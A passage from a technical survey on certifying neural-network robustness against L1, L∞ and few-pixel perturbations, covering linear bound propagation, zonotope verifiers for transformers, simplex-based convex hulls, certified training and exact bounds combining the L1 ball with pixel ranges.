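2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 0) both ReLUs output 1 and the margin is 0.5. This point is in the L1, L2 and L∞ balls of radius 1, and no point in any of them has a lower margin, because the ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2, if both ReLUs are on, and if only one is on, its output is at most 2.

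For L1, the largest absolute weight entering each ReLU is 1, so each ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Both ReLUs have negative weights in the margin, so the verifier uses their upper lines:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5 − x₁

The only nonzero coefficient is −1, so the lowest value on the L1 ball is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The bound is positive, and here it equals the true minimum. The same steps for the other norms give:

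| Norm | Range of each ReLU's input | Linear lower bound | Its lowest value | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −1 to 1 | 1.5 − x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | −1.41 to 1.41 | 1.09 − x₁ | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | −2 to 2 | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Step 4 subtracts 1 in every row, so the whole difference comes from step 1. Each upper line equals its ReLU at the two ends of the input range and overestimates it in between. In the L1 ball, both ReLU inputs reach their upper limit at (1, 0), so neither line overestimates there. In the L∞ ball, each input can reach 2, but only when the other is 0, and there the other ReLU's line gives 1 instead of 0. Everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1 of the L∞ ball, the two lines overestimate the outputs by a total of 1.

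### How the L1 advantage shrinks

In that example the L1 bound is exact because one point of the ball is the worst case for both ReLUs. Suppose instead that 784 inputs start at 0 and each feeds its own ReLU, and that a unit in the next layer adds up the outputs:

s = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + … + max(0, x₇₈₄)

With a radius of 1, s is at most 1 on the L1 ball and 784 on the L∞ ball. Each ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1 in both cases, so the upper lines are the same. They give s ≤ 392 plus half the sum of the inputs. Half the sum is at most 0.5 on the L1 ball and 392 on the L∞ ball, so the upper bounds are 392.5 and 784. The L∞ bound is exact, but the L1 bound is almost 400 times too large. Limiting an attacker to the L1 ball instead of the L∞ ball reduces the true maximum of s by a factor of 784, but reduces the upper bound by a factor of only about two.

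The loss comes from bounding each ReLU separately. Any single input can reach 1, so every line has to allow for that, even though the L1 ball lets only one input reach 1 at a time. Each undecided ReLU then adds a constant of 0.5 to the bound, and these constants remain because the dual norm in step 4 applies only to the coefficients. The resulting upper limit of 392.5 makes the next layer's lines looser too. In a deep network, this can undo most of the tightening that the dual norm provides in the first layer. Since s is convex, evaluating it at the corners of the L1 ball would give the exact maximum of 1, which is the idea behind corner-based relaxations.

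Choosing better lines for each ReLU would not help here. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues studied the best bound available to any method that relaxes each nonlinear unit separately. For a ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is a triangle bounded above by the upper line and below by the ReLU's two straight pieces. They proved that several seemingly different ways of solving the relaxed problem share the same limit. In the example with 784 inputs, even solving the triangle relaxation exactly gives 392.5.

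Salman and colleagues then spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the triangle relaxation exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solution certified only slightly larger distances than Wong and Kolter's fast method, and a gradient attack succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the exact solution certified. These measurements are for L∞ balls. The limit also applies to L1 balls, because the theory requires only a convex input set, but the size of the gap may be quite different.

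### From Fast-Lin to α,β-CROWN

Wong and Kolter arrived at the method through linear programming. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle makes finding the lowest margin a linear program, but running a general solver for every image and rival class would take too long. They instead used the program's dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions all give valid lower bounds on the minimum of the first, and showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. They also found that layer-by-layer norm bounds, the kind used in a Lipschitz product, were typically worse than theirs by many orders of magnitude.

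For each undecided ReLU, the backward pass leaves only the slope α of the lower line to choose. Wong and Kolter set it to h/(h − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Fast-Lin, introduced by Weng and colleagues, makes the same choice. CROWN, published in 2018, chooses the slope separately for each unit. According to Salman and colleagues, Wong and Kolter's algorithm reproduces Fast-Lin when it uses parallel lines and CROWN when it uses adaptive slopes, and the adaptive slopes give better verification results.

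The best slope for the lower line depends on the ReLU's input at the point where the margin is lowest. Suppose the input ranges from −1 to 3. The parallel lower line has slope 0.75 and is 0.75 too low at both ends. A line with slope 1 is exact for positive inputs but 1 too low at −1, and a line with slope 0 is exact for negative inputs but 3 too low at 3. The slope makes no difference in the two-input example above, because both ReLUs have negative weights and the bound therefore uses only their upper lines.

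The library auto_LiRPA computes these bounds automatically for general network architectures. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it and adjusts the α slopes by gradient steps to raise the final bound. If the bound is still negative, α,β-CROWN splits undecided ReLUs into on and off cases and bounds each case separately, using the β variables to encode the split.

Splitting solves the L∞ problem that the plain bound could not. If the first ReLU is off, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5. If it is on, the verifier also splits the second ReLU, and both resulting cases give 0.5 as well, so three cases are enough to certify the L∞ ball. Each further split can double the work, so splitting recovers exactness but has the same exponential worst case as exact methods. Song and colleagues list α,β-CROWN among the representative verifiers of 2026, along with CORA, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

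The algorithm can handle an L1 ball with changes only to steps 1 and 4. However, the way a particular program lets users describe the input set also affects what it can verify. If it accepts only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, the smallest box containing the L1 ball is the L∞ ball of the same radius. Certifying that box is sound but can lose most of the advantage of using the L1 ball. In the two-input example, it lowers the bound from 0.5 to −0.5.

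Much of the testing has used L∞, and L∞ results are also a poor guide to how tight the L1 bounds are, as the example with 784 inputs illustrates. Wong and Kolter's experiments all use L∞, Salman and colleagues measured L∞ distances, and Song and colleagues' protocol certifies L∞ robustness.

### Multi-norm zonotopes for transformers

DeepZ, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built, does a similar calculation but tracks a set of possible values, represented as a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the points reachable from a centre by moving along each of several directions, called generators, by any amount between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another without losing precision. For an undecided ReLU, DeepZ bounds the output between two parallel lines and adds a new generator to cover the gap between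 them.

The multipliers of a zonotope's generators vary independently, which suits an L∞ ball. A zonotope cannot reproduce an L1 ball in three or more dimensions, because every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. In three dimensions, the L1 ball is an octahedron, and its triangular faces lack this symmetry. A verifier that uses ordinary zonotopes therefore has to start from a larger set that contains the L1 ball.

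Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, extended the zonotope to handle L1 and L2 perturbations. Their multi-norm zonotope has two groups of multipliers. One group, φ, describes the input perturbation and has to satisfy a joint limit, which for L1 is |φ₁| + |φ₂| + … ≤ 1. The other group, e, consists of ordinary multipliers that each lie between −1 and 1. The value of a unit is

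c + a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

and its lowest possible value is c − max|aᵢ| − (|b₁| + |b₂| + …). The dual norm applies to the coefficients of φ, and the ordinary sum of absolute values applies to the rest.

In the two-input example, φ₁ and φ₂ are the changes to the two inputs. Each ReLU adds one ordinary multiplier, and the margin becomes 2 − φ₁ − 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂. Its lowest value is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the linear L1 bound. The loss in deeper layers occurs because every undecided ReLU adds a term to the b group, which the L1 budget does not limit. As these terms accumulate, the joint limit on φ covers a smaller share of the total uncertainty.

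Bonaert and colleagues developed the extension for transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. Zonotope and linear bounds can still handle these layers because the bounds need to hold only for values the layer can take when the input is in the ball. Attention multiplies vectors that both depend on the perturbed input, then applies the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Bonaert and colleagues derived sound zonotope rules for both operations and built them into a verifier called DeepT.

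DeepT certified average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. It also certified long sentences against an attacker who can replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues write in *GaLileo* (2024) that DeepT is more precise but slower than CROWN-BaF, an earlier transformer verifier. CROWN-BaF substitutes backwards through most of the network but switches to forward propagation in the attention layers. Forward propagation carries each layer's linear bounds, written in terms of the input, to the next layer. This is faster than backward substitution but gives looser bounds. Both modes finish with the same dual-norm step.

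DeepT and CROWN-BaF break the softmax into simpler operations, such as exponentials and a reciprocal, and relax each separately. As with the sum of 784 ReLUs, this loses the dependencies between the values, and the error grows from layer to layer. GaLileo relaxes the softmax as a single function of all its inputs. Each softmax output rises with its own input and falls with every other input, so its minimum and maximum over a box of input ranges lie at two known corners. The same property lets GaLileo choose the slope for each input separately, instead of considering a number of cases that grows exponentially with sentence length. Its certified radii are up to 3.24 times those of CROWN-BaF, with a similar running time.

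These certificates apply to slightly altered transformers. Like Bonaert and colleagues before them, Zhang and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation in the normalisation layers. This makes certification easier and, they report, reduces performance only slightly.

### Training a network to have better bounds

A bound that is loose on an ordinary network can be much tighter on a network trained to improve it. In certified training, the developer computes the worst margins that the relaxation allows and adjusts the weights to improve them. Wong and Kolter used this method to train an MNIST classifier whose error is provably below 5.8% against any L∞ perturbation of radius 0.1. Certified training can also leave fewer ReLUs undecided, as in the network that Tjeng and colleagues verified in a few seconds per image. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*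 (2024) describes training for several norms at once.

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) use a different bound for L1 balls in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*. They argue that relaxing a network layer by layer introduces gaps that grow toward the output. Their method, the Robust Upper Bound (RUB), bounds how far a rival class's score can rise above the correct class's score. In a network with one hidden layer, it works as follows.

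The rival class's score minus the correct class's score weights some ReLU outputs positively and others negatively. RUB keeps the positively weighted outputs as they are, because they are convex functions of the input. It replaces each negatively weighted output with tz, where z is the ReLU's input and t is 1 if the ReLU is on at the original image and 0 if it is off. Since tz never exceeds the ReLU's output, this replacement never lowers the difference between the scores. The resulting function is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the L1 ball at a corner, and RUB evaluates it at all 2d corners. In deeper networks, RUB carries an upper and a lower estimate for every unit from each corner to the output.

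Checking only the corners is sound here because RUB evaluates the convex bound there, not the network itself. In the earlier example with margin 0.4 − max(0, min(x₁, x₂)), where the network's corner values are misleading, RUB replaces the inner ReLU by 0 and gets a margin of −0.6 at the corner (1, 0), so it correctly does not certify the network.

Bertsimas and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then used the RUB bound to certify networks trained with several methods. The table gives the certified accuracy of RUB-trained and ordinarily trained networks. At radius 0, certified accuracy is the accuracy on unperturbed images.

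| Data set | L1 radius | RUB training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 98.01% | 97.73% |
| MNIST | 2.8 | 97.11% | 93.87% |
| MNIST | 14 | 89.77% | 10.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 90.27% | 88.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.8 | 86.02% | 77.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 | 76.21% | 15.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 50.62% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 45.66% | 37.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.71 | 32.85% | 9.02% |

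On MNIST at radius 2.8, the training raises certified accuracy by only about three percentage points, from 93.87% for a network trained in the ordinary way to 97.11%. At radius 14, it accounts for nearly all of the certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is only about 50%, and certified accuracy is about five percentage points lower at radius 5.54 and about 18 points lower at radius 27.71.

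Different rows may also describe different networks. Bertsimas and colleagues used a validation set to choose the training settings separately for each radius, so the network with 98.01% clean accuracy may not be the one with the 97.11% guarantee. In their attack experiments, for which they again chose the settings separately, the best RUB-trained MNIST network kept an accuracy of 97.03% at radius 2.8. A network's accuracy under attack cannot be lower than its certified accuracy on the same images, so the 97.03% and the 97.11% must come from different networks or different sets of test images.

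The pixel changes a given radius allows also depend on how the inputs were scaled. Bertsimas and colleagues scaled each image channel to run from 0 to 1 or standardised it, depending on which gave the more robust network. On the 0-to-1 scale, a radius of 2.8 is enough to turn two black MNIST pixels white. Standardising divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST pixels, so the same radius would correspond to about 0.86 on the original scale, too little to turn even one black pixel white. Comparing a network's radius with other published L1 radii therefore requires knowing which scaling that network used.

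RUB also requires a lot of computation, because each image needs a separate calculation for every corner of the L1 ball, which has 1,568 corners for MNIST and 6,144 for CIFAR-10. Across the three image sets, RUB training processed an average of 4.8 batches per second, compared with 473 for ordinary training. Bertsimas and colleagues limited RUB to fully connected networks on images because of its memory use.

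A faster training method, aRUB, approximates the network as linear around each training image. For each wrong class, it takes that class's score minus the correct class's score and adds the radius times the largest absolute partial derivative of this difference. It uses the largest derivative because the dual of the L1 norm is the L∞ norm. This approximation does not certify robustness, but the RUB bound can certify the trained network afterwards. The L1 version of aRUB trained about eleven times as fast as RUB and reached a certified accuracy of 96.48% on MNIST at radius 2.8. At radius 28 it reached only 26.05%, against 74.96% for RUB.

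Bertsimas and colleagues certified every network with the RUB bound, so their results compare training methods rather than bounding methods. A CROWN-type L1 bound might certify more or fewer images on the same networks. RUB is exact on the sum of 784 ReLUs, where line-by-line relaxation is almost 400 times too loose, but its fixed choice of t can be poor for a ReLU that switches on or off within the ball.

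## Tighter bounds from the corners of the ball and the range of pixel values

Ordinary bound propagation relaxes each ReLU using only the range of that ReLU's input, so it discards information about the single perturbation budget that all the inputs share. Two properties of the input set can recover some of the lost precision. A convex function on the L1 ball never exceeds the weighted average of its corner values, and every pixel value in a valid image lies between 0 and 1.

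### The exact hull of a neuron on a simplex

*Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which later papers cite as Behl et al., studies inputs in a simplex. Its first author is not the Singh who led the work on DeepZ. A simplex is the set of points whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to at most 1. In m dimensions, its m + 1 corners are the origin and the m points where one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0.

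Take a neuron that computes y = max(0, w·z + b) for an input z in the simplex. It outputs max(0, b) at the origin and max(0, wᵢ + b) at the corner for coordinate i. The relaxation consists of two constraints:

y ≥ max(0, w·z + b)

y ≤ max(0, b) + Σ zᵢ·[max(0, wᵢ + b) − max(0, b)]

The right-hand side of the upper constraint is the linear function that equals the neuron's output at every corner. The constraint is valid because the neuron is a convex function of its input, so its output at a weighted average of corners is at most the same weighted average of the corner outputs. No convex relaxation can have a lower upper limit, because any convex set that contains the neuron's corner outputs must also contain all their weighted averages. The two constraints therefore describe the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing every possible pair of input and output. The argument works for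 any convex activation function.

One upper constraint is enough because each point of a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. A box does not have this property, and the exact hull that Anderson and colleagues had earlier found for a ReLU neuron on a box needs a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The L1 ball as a simplex with twice the coordinates

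The L1 ball is not a simplex, since its centre is the midpoint of every pair of opposite corners. Singh and colleagues get around this by splitting each change into an upward and a downward part, as the mixed-integer encoding does, and measuring both as shares of the budget:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + ε(pᵢ − qᵢ), with pᵢ ≥ 0, qᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ(pᵢ + qᵢ) ≤ 1

The shares p and q together form a point in a simplex with 2d coordinates (1,568 for a digit image). Only the first layer has to change. Each weight wᵢ becomes the pair εwᵢ and −εwᵢ, and the new constant term is the neuron's input value at the original image.

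For example, on the L1 ball of radius 1 around the origin, the input to the neuron max(0, x₁ + 0.2x₂) ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to (x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1)/2. The corner-based constraint is y ≤ p₁ + 0.2p₂.

| Input | True output | Triangle relaxation allows | Corner-based hull allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
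| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hull is exact at all four corners but still allows an output of 0.5 at the centre, because p₁ and q₁ can both be 0.5 and cancel. No convex relaxation could exclude this value, since the centre lies halfway between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the outputs are 1 and 0.

Singh and colleagues also give the triangle's error at each corner. Suppose the neuron's input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, and equals s at the corner. The triangle's upper bound then exceeds the neuron's true output by −l(u − s)/(u − l) if s is at least 0, and by u(s − l)/(u − l) if s is negative. In the example, the error is 0.4 at the corner where s = 0.2. The error is zero at corners where s equals l or u, and largest where s is near 0.

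The variance of the weights is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, although the paper describes the two as proportional. If half of a neuron's weights are 1 and the other half are −1, the variance is high, yet the triangle is exact at every corner of an L1 ball. This is why the triangle lost nothing in the earlier example with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The hull helps when a neuron has a few large weights and many smaller ones.

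The corner-based hull helps most when the outputs of many such neurons are added together. For the earlier sum of 784 ReLUs, each with its own input, the corner-based constraint on each output is yᵢ ≤ pᵢ. The shares pᵢ sum to at most 1, so the outputs sum to at most 1, which is the exact maximum. The triangle relaxation gave a bound of 392.5. This improvement is consistent with the limit that Salman and colleagues established, which applies to methods that relax each ReLU as a function of one number. The corner-based hull relaxes the ReLU together with the linear function that feeds it.

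### Deeper layers

The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which do not necessarily form a simplex. But ReLU outputs are non-negative, and their sum is a convex function of the layer's input, so the sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the input simplex. Singh and colleagues evaluate the sum at each corner and call the largest value α. Dividing the layer's outputs by α puts them in a simplex, and multiplying the next layer's weights by α keeps the network's output unchanged. The same calculation then works for the next layer.

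How closely the new simplex fits the layer's possible outputs depends on the layer. In the example with 784 ReLUs, α is 1 and the simplex contains exactly the outputs that the layer can produce. For a layer with outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), α is 2, so the simplex includes the point where one output is 2 and the other is 0, although neither output can exceed 1. The fit can be far looser on a real image. If 100 units each output 1 at the original image, α is at least 100, and the simplex includes a point where one unit outputs 100 and the others output 0.

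In deeper layers, the triangle can be tighter than the corner-based constraint because it uses each neuron's separate range. Singh and colleagues therefore keep both. Any weighted average of two valid upper limits is also valid, so their solver, Simplex Verify, averages the two limits for each neuron and adjusts the averaging weights by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Each evaluation takes about as much computation as two backward passes through the network, twice as much as CROWN.

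### What the corner-based bound certified

Singh and colleagues compared Simplex Verify with an otherwise identical solver that uses only the triangle. They ran both for the same time, about 0.05 seconds per image, on the full MNIST test set and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. All but one of the networks were trained against a sparse L1 attack. The last two columns give certified accuracy.

| Network | L1 radius | Accuracy under attack | Triangle only | Simplex Verify |
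|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wide | 0.35 | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.5 | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.5 | 77.0% | 17.9% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, ordinary training | 0.5 | 73.3% | 13.5% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.5 | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, competition network, medium | 0.5 | 80.5% | 48.8% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, competition network, big | 0.2 | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |

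The corner-based constraint raised certified accuracy on every network, by 2.6 to 14.4 percentage points. The gain was smallest on the deep network, which has four convolutional layers, compared with two in the base and wide networks. If the simplex weakens from layer to layer, that would explain the smaller gain, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Most of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack remained. On the MNIST network, the attack failed on 98.2% of the images, but Simplex Verify certified fewer than half of them. The radius there allows one pixel to change by about a third of its range, if pixels run from 0 to 1. More computing time would not have helped much. Singh and colleagues also solved their relaxation to optimality on the first five networks with the commercial solver Gurobi, which took 23 to 72 seconds per image and raised certified accuracy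 by at most 1.3 points.

They also tested a solver based on the hull for a box. It certified 43.0% on MNIST, against 44.6% for Simplex Verify, and took about 4.5 seconds per image, roughly a hundred times as long. All the methods used the same hidden-neuron ranges from the triangle relaxation, so the table shows only how the corner-based constraint affects the final bound. Using that constraint to recompute the hidden ranges might certify more.

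Some inputs form a simplex without any rewriting. Singh and colleagues certified a classifier that identifies a dish from a photograph and its recipe, against an attacker who can replace the recipe with any text from a 1,000-word vocabulary. The classifier averages the word embeddings, so only each word's share of the text matters, and each corner of the simplex other than the origin is a text that repeats one word. On the two networks that kept about 85% accuracy under attack, the bound raised certified accuracy from 17.9% to 42.2% and from 8.0% to 32.8%. These networks scored 86.3% and 87.3% on unaltered inputs. A network trained on the photographs alone, which no change to the text can affect, scored 87.8%. The experiment is good evidence for the bound, but it gives no reason to prefer a certified text-and-image classifier for this task.

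### The exact bound on ball and box together

Many corners of the L1 ball are not valid images. For example, a corner that lowers a black pixel is invalid at any radius. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every corner is outside the pixel range when ε is greater than 1. A certificate for the whole ball is still sound, but it also has to cover inputs that no attacker could submit.

Finding the largest increase of a linear function over the valid part of the ball takes only a sort and a sum. Let rᵢ be the distance coordinate i can move in the direction that raises the function, which is 1 − xᵢ if the weight wᵢ is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. An attacker who moves coordinate i by sᵢ in that direction raises the function by |wᵢ|·sᵢ, where each sᵢ is at most rᵢ and the sum of all sᵢ is at most ε.

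The best attack fills the coordinates in order of absolute weight, largest first, each up to its room, until the budget runs out. If an attack instead used some of the budget on a coordinate while another with a larger absolute weight still had room, moving a small amount from the first to the second would raise the total.

With weights (3, 2, 1), rooms (0.2, 0.5, 1) and ε = 1, the attacker spends 0.2 on the first coordinate, 0.5 on the second and the remaining 0.3 on the third:

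3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.9

The dual-norm bound, which ignores the pixel range, is 3. The pixel range alone gives a bound of 0.6 + 1 + 1 = 2.6. Applying the L1 budget and the pixel range together gives a tighter bound than either does alone.

The same result follows from a formula with one free number λ, which acts as a price per unit of budget. For any λ of at least 0,

Σ|wᵢ|sᵢ ≤ λε + Σ rᵢ·max(0, |wᵢ| − λ)

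This holds because the parts of the weights up to λ contribute at most λε in total, and the part of each weight above λ contributes at most that excess times the room. In the example, λ = 3 gives the dual-norm bound of 3, λ = 0 gives the box bound of 2.6, and λ = 1 gives the exact value of 1.9. Every λ gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes it looser.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version for any linear function on a box with one additional linear constraint. They point out that this is a continuous knapsack problem, which can be solved by taking divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight. This takes on the order of n log n steps for n coordinates. The L1 budget becomes one such constraint once each change is split into its upward and downward parts. A verifier can therefore use the tighter bound wherever ordinary bound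 propagation applies the L1 dual norm, including for the ranges of hidden neurons.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) reached the same formula while working on attacks. They derived the perturbation that increases a linear function most within both the ball and the box, to find the best direction for each attack step. The sort order printed in their proposition is reversed; the correct order is from largest weight to smallest.

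The pixel range makes the best perturbation less sparse. Croce and Hein calculated that when pixel values are uniformly random, it changes more than 2ε coordinates on average for a reasonable range of radii ε. At the radius of 12 that they use for CIFAR-10, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 values, whereas the best perturbation on the ball alone changes one value by 12. Earlier L1 attacks projected a candidate onto the ball, then clipped it to the pixel range. Croce and Hein proved that this method cannot reach part of the valid set, and used their own attack to show that previous papers had overestimated L1 robustness.

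The improvement in a certificate depends on the weights and the image. At ε = 12, the dual-norm bound is twelve times the largest absolute weight, while the exact bound is at most the sum of the twelve largest absolute weights. The two bounds almost coincide if those twelve weights are nearly equal in size and their pixels can change by the full range in the worst-case direction, but the exact bound can be close to a twelfth of the dual-norm bound if one weight is much larger than the rest.

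The corner-based hull is harder to combine with the pixel range, because intersecting the ball with the box creates many new corners and the result is no longer a simplex. A verifier could keep the corner-based constraints, which remain valid on the smaller set, and apply the pixel range only when minimising the final linear function. This would be sound but would not give the exact hull of each neuron on the valid images.

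### Attacks that change a few pixels

An attacker who may change at most t pixels, each by any amount within its range, is limited in the number of changes instead of their total size. The set of images this attacker can produce is not convex. For example, when t = 1, the attacker may change either of two pixels but may not change both by half as much. Replacing the set with its convex hull does not change a linear bound, because a linear function has the same minimum over both.

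*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows that the convex hull of an ℓ0 ball is the pixel box intersected with a rescaled L1-like ball. The rescaling measures each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. For a pixel at 0.7 in the range [0, 1], a fall to 0.35 and a rise to 0.85 each count as one half. The rescaled ball contains every input whose fractions sum to at most t.

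Their proof shows that at every corner of the intersection, each pixel's share is 0 or 1, so at most t pixels have changed. Suppose instead that at some corner one pixel has used a share strictly between 0 and 1. If the shares sum to less than t, that share can move slightly up or down, so the point lies midway between two others in the set and is not a corner. If they sum to exactly t, which is a whole number, another pixel must also have a fractional share. Either share can then rise slightly while the other falls by the same amount, so the point is again a midpoint and not a corner.

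If every pixel in an image is pure black or pure white, the shares equal the absolute changes, and the hull is exactly the L1 ball of radius t intersected with the pixel range. For other greyscale images, the hull is smaller. The L1 ball of radius t contains the hull in both cases, so an L1 certificate of radius t also covers every change to t pixels.

In high dimensions, dropping the box from this description hardly changes the volume. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give formulas for both volumes. At t = 2, the rescaled ball is 60% larger than the hull in three dimensions, about 1% larger in ten, and about 0.002% larger in twenty. The effect on linear bounds is much greater. On the hull, the largest possible decrease of a linear function is the sum of the t largest contributions from single pixels. On the rescaled ball alone, it is t times the largest contribution, because the attacker can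 apply the whole perturbation to one pixel and push it far outside its range.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ at the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where it equals 3.95. Each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker may change two of them. Changing y₁ alone can lower the function by at most 1.4, changing y₂ by at most 3, and changing y₃ by at most 11.55.

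| Input set | Largest decrease | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hull of all two-coordinate changes | 11.55 + 3 = 14.55 | −10.60 |
| Whole box | 11.55 + 3 + 1.4 = 15.95 | −12.00 |
| Rescaled ball without the box | 2 × 11.55 = 23.10 | −19.15 |

The rescaled ball gives the worst bound here. With only three coordinates, its volume is a third larger than the box's. In high dimension its volume is far smaller than the box's, but it can still give a worse bound because a linear function reaches its extremes over the ball at the tips. The box cuts off only these tips, which contain almost none of the ball's volume. In the small network this example comes from, only the hull's bounds prove the desired property.

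Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the exact bound to GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that runs on graphics processors, with little effect on its running time. On its own, the verifier still gave weak results. They tested eight networks on 100 images each, with an attacker who could change any one pixel. On the best network, the verifier certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact method had shown to be robust. On four others, including the one for CIFAR-10, it certified none. The bound over the input set was exact in all these tests, so the loss came from relaxing the ReLUs.

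The gain was clearer inside CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks. CoVerD chooses groups of pixels so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one group. Each group often has many more than t pixels. CoVerD then uses GPUPoly to try to certify the image against arbitrary changes within each group, and splits any group where certification fails. With the exact bound, GPUPoly only has to cover changes to t pixels in the group, so it succeeds on larger groups and CoVerD needs fewer of them.

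This made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The comparison used the hardest setting for each network, which was three to six changed pixels for the MNIST networks. It ran on eight A100 GPUs with a limit of five hours per image. The ratios leave out images on which the original CoVerD timed out in all three runs, one of which took about 73 minutes with the new bound. The new version was slower on some images that both versions finished within minutes. A version that used the rescaled ball without the box was slower than the original CoVerD.

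### Whether fitting the true input set pays off

A more precise description of the input set gives tighter bounds, but each bound may take more computation. Verifiers that split a problem into subproblems compute many bounds, so the extra computation can outweigh the benefit.

Zhou and colleagues argue for fast calculations. Their method tightens the ranges of hidden neurons using linear constraints that arise during the search. It handles one constraint exactly and several by adjusting one multiplier at a time. In their tests, the method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

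Even with this fast method, reducing the number of subproblems sometimes increased the running time. On one benchmark of control systems, the tighter version cut the number of subproblems by 96% and the running time from 115 to 84 seconds. On the nn4sys benchmark, it cut the subproblems by 52%, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A looser version that only shrinks the input box took 1,194 seconds on nn4sys.

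*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a preprint under review, proposes using exact optimisation in only one step. The verifier computes its linear bound over a box as usual, then uses a linear program to find the worst value of that bound on the true region. If the region is a union of convex pieces, it solves one program for each piece. In a spacecraft-docking problem, the goal was to prove that a function was negative on an octagonal region. The bound's worst value over the box was +23.1, at a point outside the octagon. Its worst value over the octagon was −0.82, which completed the proof without any splitting.

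Their cleanest comparison adds this step to Clip-and-Verify and changes nothing else in the search. The times are for a single processor.

| System | Inputs | Subproblems before | Subproblems after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 28 | 8 | 6.6 s | 5.1 s |
| Robot arm | 4 | 303,942 | 167,795 | 9,701 s | 8,806 s |
| Epidemic control | 8 | 474,538 | 366,869 | 6,078 s | 5,791 s |

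The number of subproblems fell by between 23% and 71%, but the running time fell by only between 5% and 23%. Most of the benefit came from a few difficult cases. In the hardest region of the robot-arm problem, the number of subproblems dropped from 36,372 to 1,890 and the time from 103 to 10.4 seconds.

The paper's headline figures are larger because they compare methods that differ in more than this step. The 47-fold reduction in branching on the hardest region comes from comparing Clip-and-Verify with a separate, simpler search algorithm. In the direct comparison on the same system, the maximum amount of branching fell only from 42,543 to 38,125. A single processor finished the epidemic problem 6.1 times as fast as a graphics processor, but Clip-and-Verify was already 4.2 times as fast when it treated each region separately on one processor.

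None of these systems has more than eight inputs, and the experiments include no images or L1 balls. Exact fitting is easier to justify in one respect for an L1 ball restricted to the pixel range, because the exact bound requires a sort instead of a linear program. A verifier can compute this bound fast enough to use it for every hidden neuron as well as for the final bound.

Using the L1 ball only to compute the final bound may not be enough to certify an input. In the earlier example with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, this leaves the bound at −0.5, so the verifier also has to compute the ReLU ranges over the L1 ball.

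## Randomized smoothing with Laplace and uniform noise

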